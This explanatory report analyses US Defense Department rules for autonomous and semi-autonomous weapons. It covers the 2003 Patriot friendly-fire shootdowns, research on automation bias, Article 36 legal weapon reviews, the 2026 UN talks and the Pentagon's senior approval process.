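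The word "maximize" sets no minimum probability, so a crew that follows every rule with an hour-old sighting may have maximized a probability of less than 1%. The directive's general definition is a better safeguard here because a semi-autonomous weapon must be *intended* to engage only what an operator selected, and nobody who knew those odds could seriously claim that intention.

### How the same missile changes category

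The missile is semi-autonomous when a commander fires it at one boat sighted six minutes earlier. If the commander has no sighting and sends the same missile into a strait to hit any boat of that class, it is working as an autonomous weapon, even though its code is the same. A whole class of boat is not a "specific target group", so no operator has selected the target. The commander needs specific approval for this use unless one of the exemptions applies.

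Bad intelligence creates a harder case. An operator picks one boat from a sighting that he believes is six minutes old, but it is an hour old because a clerk miscopied the time. The operator still intends to hit only that boat, so the missile is still formally semi-autonomous. But its seeker searches only within 3 kilometers of the reported position. On the earlier assumptions, that area has about a 1% chance of containing the boat and a 5% chance of containing a lookalike. The missile will probably find nothing, and if it attacks, it will most likely hit a vessel that nobody selected.

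Control through training and procedures is "built in" only in a limited sense. It is in place before activation, but it depends on the unit's habits. Testers can examine a boundary check in software, and it works the same way on every launch, whereas a procedure works only if crews carry it out each time, even when they are tired. A commander can also change a procedure in an afternoon, and regression tests of the software would not detect the change. Operational testers can try out procedures with real crews, but the results apply only while crews keep following the tested version.

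### Duties to certify, review and stay within the tests

The directive requires the military services, the commander of US Special Operations Command and the heads of defense agencies to certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures, so that operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. Doctrine here means the armed forces' general principles for fighting with a weapon. The directive sets no number of training hours, pass mark or expiry date, and does not require an examiner from outside the organization.

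The same officials must periodically review training, procedures and doctrine to make sure operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do autonomously, including when an enemy interferes with it. The directive sets no schedule for these reviews. Only operators need a certificate, though a commander who misunderstands the weapon can do more damage than an operator by sending it to the wrong place.

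Weapons that go to senior review face a stricter test. Before fielding, officials must verify that someone has *demonstrated* that the training, procedures and interfaces allow people to exercise judgment, and that operators and commanders use the training material. The homing missile does not need this check as long as it counts as semi-autonomous, although its classification depends on procedures more than most weapons' classifications do.

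Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as transport, must use each weapon in line with its design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine and procedures, and with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. They must also include these weapons in operational planning "as appropriate". For the valley weapon, planners would need to tell friendly radar units and air traffic controllers where it will search and for how long.

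All of this depends on knowledge passing from testers to the people who write doctrine, and from them to trainers, crews and planners, which did not happen in 2003.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In today's terms, the automatic mode makes Patriot an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

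The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait just before midnight GMT on March 22. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest official account. As the pilot began to descend, a Patriot battery's screen showed the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery. The Tornado did not reply to the system's electronic "friend or foe" query. The Patriot crew fired in self-defense and killed both men aboard the plane.

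The British inquiry found many contributory faults, including in the software and in crew training. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types in use worldwide, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practiced on generic threats instead of false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

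The battery was also "operating autonomously", which here means that it was largely cut off from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it relied on a radio relay through another battery. It had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not show. The people who wrote the return route had not considered where the Patriots were.

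Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, gave a narrower account. It blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence because the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted the rules themselves among the causes.

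Accounts also differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry put it at about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, gave less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably better, because the inquiry had witness statements and the flight recorder, while Hawley mentioned his figure in passing. With a minute, a crew trained to question the classification could have done so, but in ten seconds it could have done very little.

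The second shootdown came on April 2, near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's summary. One battery mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which recorded the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded the jet was a target. Each report made the operators at all three places more confident. The center then ordered two missiles fired, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The summary did not explain why the operators mistook a plane for a missile, which flies faster.

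*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this happened. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the crews' performance. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had told batteries to leave the system in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before it fired. On April 2, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battle told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Near the expected intercept point, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which found the jet rather than a ballistic missile.

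That is the lock-on-after-launch problem in a real war, with the wrong object in the basket. Hawley's version also changes the meaning of Central Command's statement that the center "ordered" the launch, because the officer apparently did not know that the order would fire anything, or had forgotten. The two shootdowns had faults of the same kinds:

| Kind of fault | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
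| Classification software | Overly broad criteria matched a descending jet | Interference created a false missile track |
| Operating mode | Largely automatic protocol, though the British account has the crew launching | Automatic mode, with only the launchers' standby setting preventing fire |
| Training | Crews learned to trust the system and did not practice on false alarms | The director did not know or remember what "ready" would do in that mode |
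| Procedure | Weak rules for self-defense, missing codes, a route that ignored the batteries | A new standby routine that turned an order to prepare into an order to fire |

In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. It called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success because none of the nine ballistic missiles caused damage, but found that the system's largely automatic operation suited this war poorly.

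Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot units shot down a friendly aircraft on roughly one in 20,000. Because the units had only nine real missiles to fire at, those two shootdowns made up 18% of their 11 engagements. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles and the error rate had been the same, friendly fire would have made up 2 of 902 engagements, or 0.2%. "Trust the system" might have been sensible doctrine for that heavier attack, even though the software would have been identical.

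### What the Army knew beforehand

The Army had evidence from operational tests that Patriot could confuse one kind of target with another, as Hawley found in a review of some 20 years of test reports, but that information never reached crew training or written procedures. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes, and nobody tested whether they could. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), a 2003 Army briefing also noted that too few aircraft had been identified in earlier exercises in the region, and it recommended running the system manually.

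When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. Attitudes changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot appeared to do well against Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for manual control. Hawley writes that the Army then reduced both the training and the experience level of its crews.

Hawley has a stake in this argument, because he had warned against automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootdowns proved him right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board, which did not share his history with the system, both reached similar conclusions about training.

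The Army was slow to fix these problems. In a 2006 test of new software meant to correct the faults, friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", and the test unit had not met its training goals. By 2017 the Army had added a layer of oversight to firing decisions and was teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that the Army had barely lengthened the courses, and that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient.

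In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes the Navy's investigation, which found that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The ship had a working procedure for stopping an attack, but the watch officer with the authority to use it gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

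### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Hawley blamed it for much of what the Patriot crews did. Laboratory studies support the idea, though few have tested soldiers.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, those students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, they followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

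Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced and 45% for the most experienced.

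General training in AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave chatbot advice on six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half the doctors received advice with errors planted in three of the cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment.

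*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite of the directive, and Lauren Kahn, is the study closest to air defense. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew more. A short course could therefore make a crew more likely to rely too much on AI than either no training or longer training would.

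None of these participants faced an incoming missile or had a commander telling them to trust the system, so the percentages do not apply to a Patriot crew. The experiments also included many more errors than an operator would normally see. Over-reliance could be worse in real use, because a crew has little reason to check a machine that has been right for months. Trainers should therefore include convincing false alarms and score crews on how many they catch. Certification under the directive does not require either practice.

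### Can commanders build judgment into a plan?

If operators are such weak checks, control has to come from elsewhere. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that it comes from judgments made throughout a weapon's life. Designers choose the training data and the display. Commanders then decide whether to use the weapon, set its operating area and permitted targets, train the unit, and oversee maintenance and updates. These decisions can matter more than a last-minute intervention, and operators may have the least control of anyone involved. According to the article, commanders need to understand the risks of the particular weapon, but they don't need to write code.

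The Patriot case supports much of this. Before the Tornado appeared on the screen, other people had chosen the classification criteria, planned the route and deployed the battery without its communications equipment. Maintenance also mattered. Ground crews checked the Tornado's encrypted identification signal before the engines started, and it passed, but a check after takeoff might have exposed the fault. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an after-takeoff check for every aircraft.

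But the same evidence shows that commanders can embed bad judgment just as firmly. "React quickly, engage early, trust the system" was a considered view of how to fight, and years of drill had made it automatic. A commander also introduced the standby routine to try to add human control, and less than two weeks later it contributed to Lieutenant White's death. After that the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defense. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to ask permission.

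According to the article, commanders need information about how a system can fail. For Patriot, this information existed but did not reach commanders in a usable form, so an individual commander's good judgment would not have been enough. When many people share control, each can also easily assume that someone else has dealt with a danger. Patriot's developers, for example, left operators to deal with the software's errors, but the operators' training had taught them that the software had no errors worth worrying about.

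A new procedure therefore needs a test before units rely on it, just as a software change does. A crew could have tested the standby routine by putting a simulator in automatic mode, creating a false track and giving the order to bring the launchers to ready, and one trial would have revealed the problem. The directive requires further testing when a weapon's design or operating environment changes enough to need it, but it requires only "periodic" review of procedures. A procedure written in wartime may cause harm before the next review.

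### Who will write doctrine under the Autonomous Warfare Command

Under the current directive, each service develops doctrine, procedures and training for its own autonomous weapons, and Special Operations Command does the same for its weapons. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff develops and publishes joint doctrine, which covers operations by more than one service. The other combatant commands use the weapons within those rules.

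Defense Secretary Hegseth's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command could change that division, but no public document yet gives it responsibility for doctrine. Vincent reports that its approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by integrating the joint force and industry to build and sustain uncrewed systems quickly. The November 30 memo on setting up the command sets dates for guidance to the forces and for new career fields in robotics, which will affect training, but it does not mention doctrine. The services and the chairman keep their current responsibilities until the directive changes.

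The plan to give the command "service-like authorities" is the best clue to its role. Special Operations Command has such powers, so the directive lists its commander beside the heads of the services. If the department added the new commander to that list, the command would write procedures, train and certify operators, and submit weapons for senior review. Creating a combatant command requires legislation, and officials planned to consult Congress on the new powers by December 31. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the authority he already has, according to the memo.

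Each military service will set up a component under the new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Army has also ordered a separate Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Without a clear division of work, two headquarters could issue different rules for the same drone.

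A single author would avoid that, and could pass lessons from one service's crews to all the others. But then a command whose mission is to build and deploy drones quickly would also certify their operators and decide when its own procedures need revision. The Army similarly owned Patriot and judged whether its crews were ready.

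## The legal review of a new weapon

Long before a crew trains on the valley weapon, a government lawyer has to determine whether the armed forces may lawfully have it. This weapon review covers three questions:

1. Does a treaty that binds the state ban the weapon? No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, so for the valley weapon the answer depends mainly on the warhead. If it scattered bomblets, the Convention on Cluster Munitions would probably rule it out for that treaty's parties, but the United States is not one of them.
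2. Is it of a kind that causes unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries to fighters that go beyond any military purpose? An ordinary explosive warhead passes, but a poisoned bullet does not.
3. Can its users direct it at a specific lawful target and limit its effects as the law requires? In 1944 and 1945 Japan released thousands of bomb-carrying balloons to drift across the Pacific, and nobody could choose what they would hit. Such a balloon would fail.

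An explosion injures people in the same way whether a person or a program chose the target, so autonomy mainly affects the third question.

### Article 36 and the US rules

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined it to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Because of the word "some", a reviewer who finds one lawful use must still identify any expected uses that would break the law, though not every possible misuse.

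The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so a single review at the end is too late. A state that buys a drone abroad has to review it too. The duty also covers new means and methods of warfare, which can include a new way of using an old weapon. But the article does not specify who should do the review, what evidence they need or whether the state must publish anything.

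The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though its military lawyers have reviewed new weapons since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. Two Department of Defense policies now require these reviews, Directive 5000.01 on acquisition and Directive 2311.01 on the law of war. Directive 3000.09 applies both policies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies must ensure that lawyers review any intended acquisition, procurement or modification of these weapons, including those exempt from senior review. The directive's waiver for urgent military need does not cover this legal review.

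Weapons that go to senior review need a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding, both in coordination with the department's General Counsel. The early review is useful because a legal problem is cheaper to fix while the weapon is still a design than at fielding, when the department may have bought hundreds.

The American duty rests on directives, so the department can change it alone, whereas a party to the Protocol remains bound by Article 36 regardless of its defense ministry's policies.

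### What the review leaves to the commander

An attack with a weapon that has passed legal review can still be unlawful, as when a soldier murders a civilian with a lawful rifle. Anyone planning or carrying out an attack must therefore also apply three rules. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions require attackers to take practical steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

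For the valley weapon, the work divides roughly like this:

| | Weapon review | Judgment for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Government lawyers | The commander and planners, with legal advice |
| Evidence | Design, test results and planned use | Today's intelligence about this valley |
| Target | Can the weapon tell enemy radars from civilian transmitters where units plan to use it? | Is an enemy radar likely to be here, and what else is transmitting? |
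| Civilian harm | How far do the blast and fragments reach? | Who is likely to be nearby, and is the radar worth the expected harm? |
| Result | Approval, approval with conditions, or refusal | Launch, a change of plan, or cancellation |

Autonomy makes this division harder to maintain. When lawyers review a rifle, they can assume that someone will look at the target before firing. For the valley weapon, an engineer sets how closely a signal must match the stored library, and the weapon applies that setting in every attack. The engineer therefore makes part of the distinction judgment months before an attack, and the reviewer may be the last lawyer to examine it.

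Proportionality is harder to build into software. If the software forbids attacks within 200 meters of a mapped building, it treats a radar guarding an empty depot the same as one guiding missiles toward a plane with 100 soldiers aboard, although destroying the second has far more military value. The right distance depends on the battle that day, so a reviewer cannot solve this by choosing a better one in advance.

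A reviewer can ask whether a commander will be able to make the judgment before launch, for everything the weapon might do during its operating time. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a paper by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision, suggests how. Its questions include whether the area is small enough for a commander to assess the consequences of each possible attack, and whether circumstances could change during the search in a way that makes an attack unlawful.

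The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, contains a related rule that nobody may use such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Under this rule, the time and area limits become legal evidence. If a commander can predict who will be in the valley for forty minutes but not for six hours, a weapon with a forty-minute limit may pass, while the same weapon with a six-hour search would not.

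The review then has to cover the instructions for using the weapon as well as the weapon itself. For example, if the valley weapon is lawful only because the crew's card forbids launches near airports, the lawyer has to read both the card and the specification.

### Which test results a reviewer needs

Much of the campaign group's list concerns tests. Applied to the valley weapon, a lawyer would need to know:

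- which objects fit the target profile, including civilian ones
- how often the weapon confused them in trials, and in what terrain, weather and jamming
- how reliably it stayed within its limits of area and time
- how far its warhead's effects reach
- what it reports to a commander after launch, and whether the commander can still stop it.

No treaty sets a maximum error rate. Even a well-measured rate does not settle the matter, because its consequences depend on where units use the weapon. Suppose trials show that the weapon attacks 90% of the enemy radars it encounters and 1% of similar civilian transmitters. A unit sends enough weapons to attack everything they identify as an enemy radar. If there are *r* radars and *c* civilian transmitters, the expected share of attacks that hit civilian transmitters is:

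0.01*c* / (0.01*c* + 0.9*r*)

| Invented setting | Enemy radars | Civilian transmitters | Expected correct attacks | Expected wrongful attacks | Wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border valley | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Farmland | 5 | 50 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Edge of a city | 1 | 200 | 0.9 | 2 | 69% |

Every row describes the same weapon with the same error rates. In the border valley its users can direct it at enemy radars, but at the edge of the city it would mostly hit civilian transmitters. A reviewer could approve it for the first setting and refuse it for the third, which is the kind of answer the phrase "in some or all circumstances" calls for.

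The reviewer can also turn the calculation into a condition for using the weapon. If the wrongful share must stay below 5% and the unit expects one enemy radar, the area may contain at most four similar civilian transmitters. The law does not set the 5% figure, so someone has to choose and defend it. Meeting the condition does not by itself make an attack lawful. If the commander knows that one of the four transmitters belongs to a hospital, he still has to take precautions to spare it.

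Conditions from the legal review help only if they reach the people who launch the weapon. Patriot's test results never reached those people. The Department of Defense directive lists what combatant commanders must follow, and the list does not include conditions from the legal review. A careful reviewer would therefore withhold approval until the procedures included the limit of four transmitters.

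#### When results are missing

Missing test results are normal at the preliminary review because there may be no working prototype yet. The lawyer can examine the design and the test plan, and specify what the trials must show before the final review. For the valley weapon, the lawyer might ask for trials near civilian weather radars.

If those results are still missing at the end, the lawyer can refuse approval, wait for more trials or approve use only in the conditions that the testers covered. If there were no trials in snow, for example, the approval could forbid launches in snow. The reviewer should not treat a lack of recorded failures as evidence of safety. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state to *determine* whether use would be lawful, and a lawyer cannot do that without relevant evidence.

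The US directive does not require the lawyers reviewing a weapon to see its test results. Before fielding, senior officials must verify that the weapon has been assessed in testing and that the legal review is complete, but these are separate requirements. A good lawyer would ask for the results, but the cuts to the Pentagon's test office make it more likely that the only results come from the service that wants the weapon.

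Governments also disagree about how demanding the tests should be. The December draft called for testing that includes "realistic simulations". At the September 2 meeting of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted to keep the word "realistic". Ukraine argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom wanted simulation only "when necessary", because other evidence may be enough. The British position is sensible for a simple weapon, but for a recognition system trained on data, simulation may be the only affordable way to search widely for failures before a review.

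Several delegations also wanted weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The British delegate pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. So under existing law a reviewer could not reject a weapon merely because nobody can explain its decisions, but could if that meant nobody could tell where it was safe to use. Australia proposed nearly this standard, asking that a weapon be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment and keep its effects lawful.

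### When a changed weapon needs another review

The US requirement for legal review of weapon modifications has no stated threshold. But an approved weapon must return to the three senior officials for review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. A smaller change can therefore require legal review without senior review.

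The UN group debated how to describe the changes to a weapon that should prompt a legal review. Its December draft called for a review of changes with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. A later version used "substantial", which made Mexico and Belgium uneasy. The United Kingdom preferred "material", a term more familiar to weapon reviewers. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair adopted "material" throughout the revised draft of September 3 because "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is not much clearer by itself, but it directs attention to whether a change, even one of a few lines of code, could alter the result of the legal review.

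Applied to the valley weapon, the test might work as follows:

| Change | Another legal review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A tougher launch tube | No | The targets and effects stay the same |
| A battery that doubles the flight time | Yes, if units will use the extra time | A commander's estimate of who is in the valley may not hold for that long |
| One more enemy radar in the signal library | Yes, if civilian transmitters send similar signals | The weapon may confuse new objects with targets |
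| A retrained recognizer | Usually | Retraining can change any of its decisions |
| Radio relay trucks as a new kind of target | Yes | Civilians use similar trucks, so the earlier evidence does not apply |
| Separate software that assigns the weapon's targets | Yes, for the whole system | The program now makes a choice that the first review attributed to the weapon or a person |

The last row comes from the campaign group Article 36, which argues that if an armed drone under direct human control starts taking targeting instructions from a separate computer, lawyers should review the combined system, even if nobody has altered the drone. This would close much of the gap that CSIS found in the directive's definitions, at least for legal reviews.

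A lawyer cannot conduct a full review every week, so frequent updates could be handled by agreeing in advance on which ones need a new review. The lawyer might allow engineers to release a retrained recognizer if it performs no worse than the approved version on every kind of civilian transmitter in a fixed set of tests, and require a new review otherwise. This saves time, but it catches only the problems that the tests can detect. The update that let the weapon resume attacks after an abort would pass, because it did not change the recognizer. Engineers would therefore have to report changes in the weapon's behavior as well as in its accuracy.

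Learning during use is even harder to review, because a weapon that adjusts itself in flight is no longer the one the lawyer reviewed. The December draft would have states ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. That rule would protect the limits on where and how long the weapon operates, but it would not clearly stop target-recognition software from changing what it classifies as a radar. A simpler condition is to freeze the software before launch and treat anything learned from the mission as a proposed modification for the next version.

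### Are national reviews enough?

Some governments see no need for new international rules on autonomous weapons. Russia took this view at a September 2026 preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, arguing that existing law fully applies and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Without new rules, national reviews are the main way to apply the law to a new weapon before anyone uses it.

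There is a good case for relying on national legal reviews. A national reviewer can examine a particular weapon and its secret test data, which no state would give to an international inspector. The legal questions do not depend on the technology, so states can review a weapon without first agreeing on what counts as autonomous. The same questions also apply to weapons that treaty negotiators have not imagined.

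The most obvious objection is that many states do not seem to conduct reviews. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but researchers have usually listed about twenty or fewer with an established review procedure. The true number is uncertain because states do not have to report their reviews. Joining the Protocol is also a poor guide to whether a state conducts them. Ukraine told the UN group on September 2 that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none.

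Defenders can fairly reply that this is a failure of compliance, and that a government that ignores Article 36 might ignore a new treaty too. But a new treaty could require states to report whether they have a review procedure, which Article 36 does not. Such reports would at least show importers of armed drones whether they are relying on a seller's review in place of their own.

Standards differ too. Two lawyers could read the same trial report on the valley weapon and both make a determination, even if one would accept a wrongful share of 10% and the other would accept no more than 1%. The United Kingdom encourages states to exchange their practices voluntarily, which it thinks would build confidence in the standards they apply. Shared exercises may help more than descriptions of procedure, because lawyers who disagree about a fictional weapon can find out why without revealing anything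 about a real one. During the September session, the UN's disarmament research institute ran four workshops where delegates could apply the law to realistic fictional scenarios, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

Secrecy is harder to overcome. Outsiders usually cannot learn what a review concluded, or even whether it happened. States have a sound reason to hide some of the evidence, since an enemy could use a list of the signals that confuse the valley weapon to choose which decoys to build. But a state could safely publish its procedure, how many weapons it reviewed in a year, and how many it refused or approved with conditions. Britain and Australia have published accounts of their procedures.

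#### Human control as a review criterion

The campaign group mainly objects that reviewers apply only existing law, which does not explicitly require human control. It proposes a treaty requiring meaningful human control over individual attacks, with guidance on how reviewers should assess it. States would then enforce this requirement through their national reviews.

A defender of the present system can answer that control already matters in a review, because the valley weapon fails the third question if nobody can keep it away from civilian transmitters. The two positions differ over an accurate weapon that nobody closely controls, such as one that patrols an empty ocean for a month and attacks only enemy warships, which it recognizes almost perfectly. Its commander does not know when or where it will strike. A reviewer might well pass it today, because its users can direct it at lawful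 targets and its effects are limited. Under the proposed duty it could fail, because no person has the information to judge each attack.

The disagreement is partly about whether human control is a way of obeying the law or a separate requirement. More or better reviews cannot settle that. The proposed duty would not fix the other weaknesses by itself either, because the same national lawyers would apply it, often in secret. The campaign group accepts that reviews would be necessary under a new treaty, but says they would not be enough.

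### What the 2026 UN talks agreed

The UN group met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. The group needed consensus to adopt its report, so any party could block it.

Legal reviews were a difficult subject because the parties have different duties. The December draft said that states "should" conduct reviews, "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, objected in March that reviews are already a legal obligation under Article 36 of the Protocol. It wanted the quoted phrase removed so that the section could become the basis of binding rules. But states that had never joined the Protocol worried that a plain "must" might indirectly bind them to one of its articles.

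Ukraine thought this worry was misplaced and described weapon reviews as an emerging standard of international law that did not depend on membership in the Protocol. Peru feared the opposite, that the words "as appropriate" in the draft would weaken a duty many states already had. On September 3 the chair reworded the paragraph to allow for varying national obligations.

The text on the group's last afternoon used "must". According to the United Nations transcript of September 4, Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, accepted the word with a statement for the record. It said it understood "must" to reflect existing obligations, so each state would conduct reviews only as its own obligations require. It also denied that its acceptance made the wording evidence of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. The group adopted its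 report by consensus that evening.

On that reading, the agreement restates a duty that some states already have and creates none for the others. It still has some value because states outside the Protocol accepted a text that treats legal review as a normal part of acquiring these weapons, and the drafts explicitly extended the idea to modified systems. But Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, so states that exchange practice will probably share methods more than evidence.

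The group dropped a paragraph that would have made clear what states must do when a weapon fails its legal review. In the December version, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. The chair removed the paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing law. The US directive is firmer because it allows the services to consider supporting only weapons consistent with applicable law.

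The report's description of these weapons may also matter to reviewers, because the chair recorded that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone like the Altius, which is semi-autonomous under the US directive as long as units intend to use it that way, could therefore fall within the UN description. A government that followed that description would have to review the drone's autonomous mode even if it planned never to switch that mode on.

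Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Austria, which regretted the late deletions, also wanted negotiations to begin. The existing treaty's parties met in November but did not agree to start negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and reports that the outcome left open whether future measures would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to US and Russian opposition.

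A binding treaty could change a reviewer's work far more than the paragraph on legal reviews does. In August the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as warships. Under such a treaty, a lawyer could reject a weapon with a target profile for people at the first question, without any test results. The valley weapon, which targets military radars, could still pass that question, and the lawyer would then have to ask how often it mistakes an airport for a military radar.

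## Senior approval and the exception for urgent military need

Besides a lawyer's approval, the valley weapon needs approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding, because it attacks without supervision and fits none of the exemptions. Each time, the same few officials must consider its design, testing, use and legal review together. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive both senior approvals in cases of urgent military need, though people often misdescribe what that waiver removes.

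### Who gives the approvals

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, three officials decide on approval before development, and three decide again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. In 2012 a single under secretary did both of those jobs. Writing in *Noteworthy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 edition, attributes the change to a split of that office in 2018.

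All three officials must agree, and the directive sets no deadline for their decision. In the directive's flow chart, a failed review leads to a box marked "Do not develop or field the system."

The service that wants the weapon sends its request to the under secretary for policy. According to Scharre, the 2012 edition did not make clear where to send it. A working group, new in 2023, then helps the three officials examine the request. Its members are all government employees, with no outside experts, and come from the offices of the under secretaries, the General Counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and the Joint Staff. The group also advises a service on whether a weapon needs the review, but only if the service asks.

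A team can build and fly early prototypes without senior approval because formal development begins fairly late. For the largest programs it starts at Milestone B, the decision to engineer a product for production, and for others after the preliminary design review. The directive requires both approvals only if the department will develop the weapon and then field it, so a munition that a company has already finished needs only the fielding approval. This matters in an emergency, when the quickest weapon to get is usually one that already exists.

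### The seven conditions at each approval

The three officials must verify seven conditions each time. The table groups them by subject, so some cells hold more than one.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment in the way they will plan and use the weapon | The service has demonstrated that the weapon, interface, procedures and training allow that judgment. Operators and commanders have adequate training and use it. Trained operators can readily understand the interface |
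| Engagement limits | The design keeps attacks within the intended time, area and other limits, or else stops or obtains an operator's input. The design and manner of use account for risks to non-targets | No separate condition |
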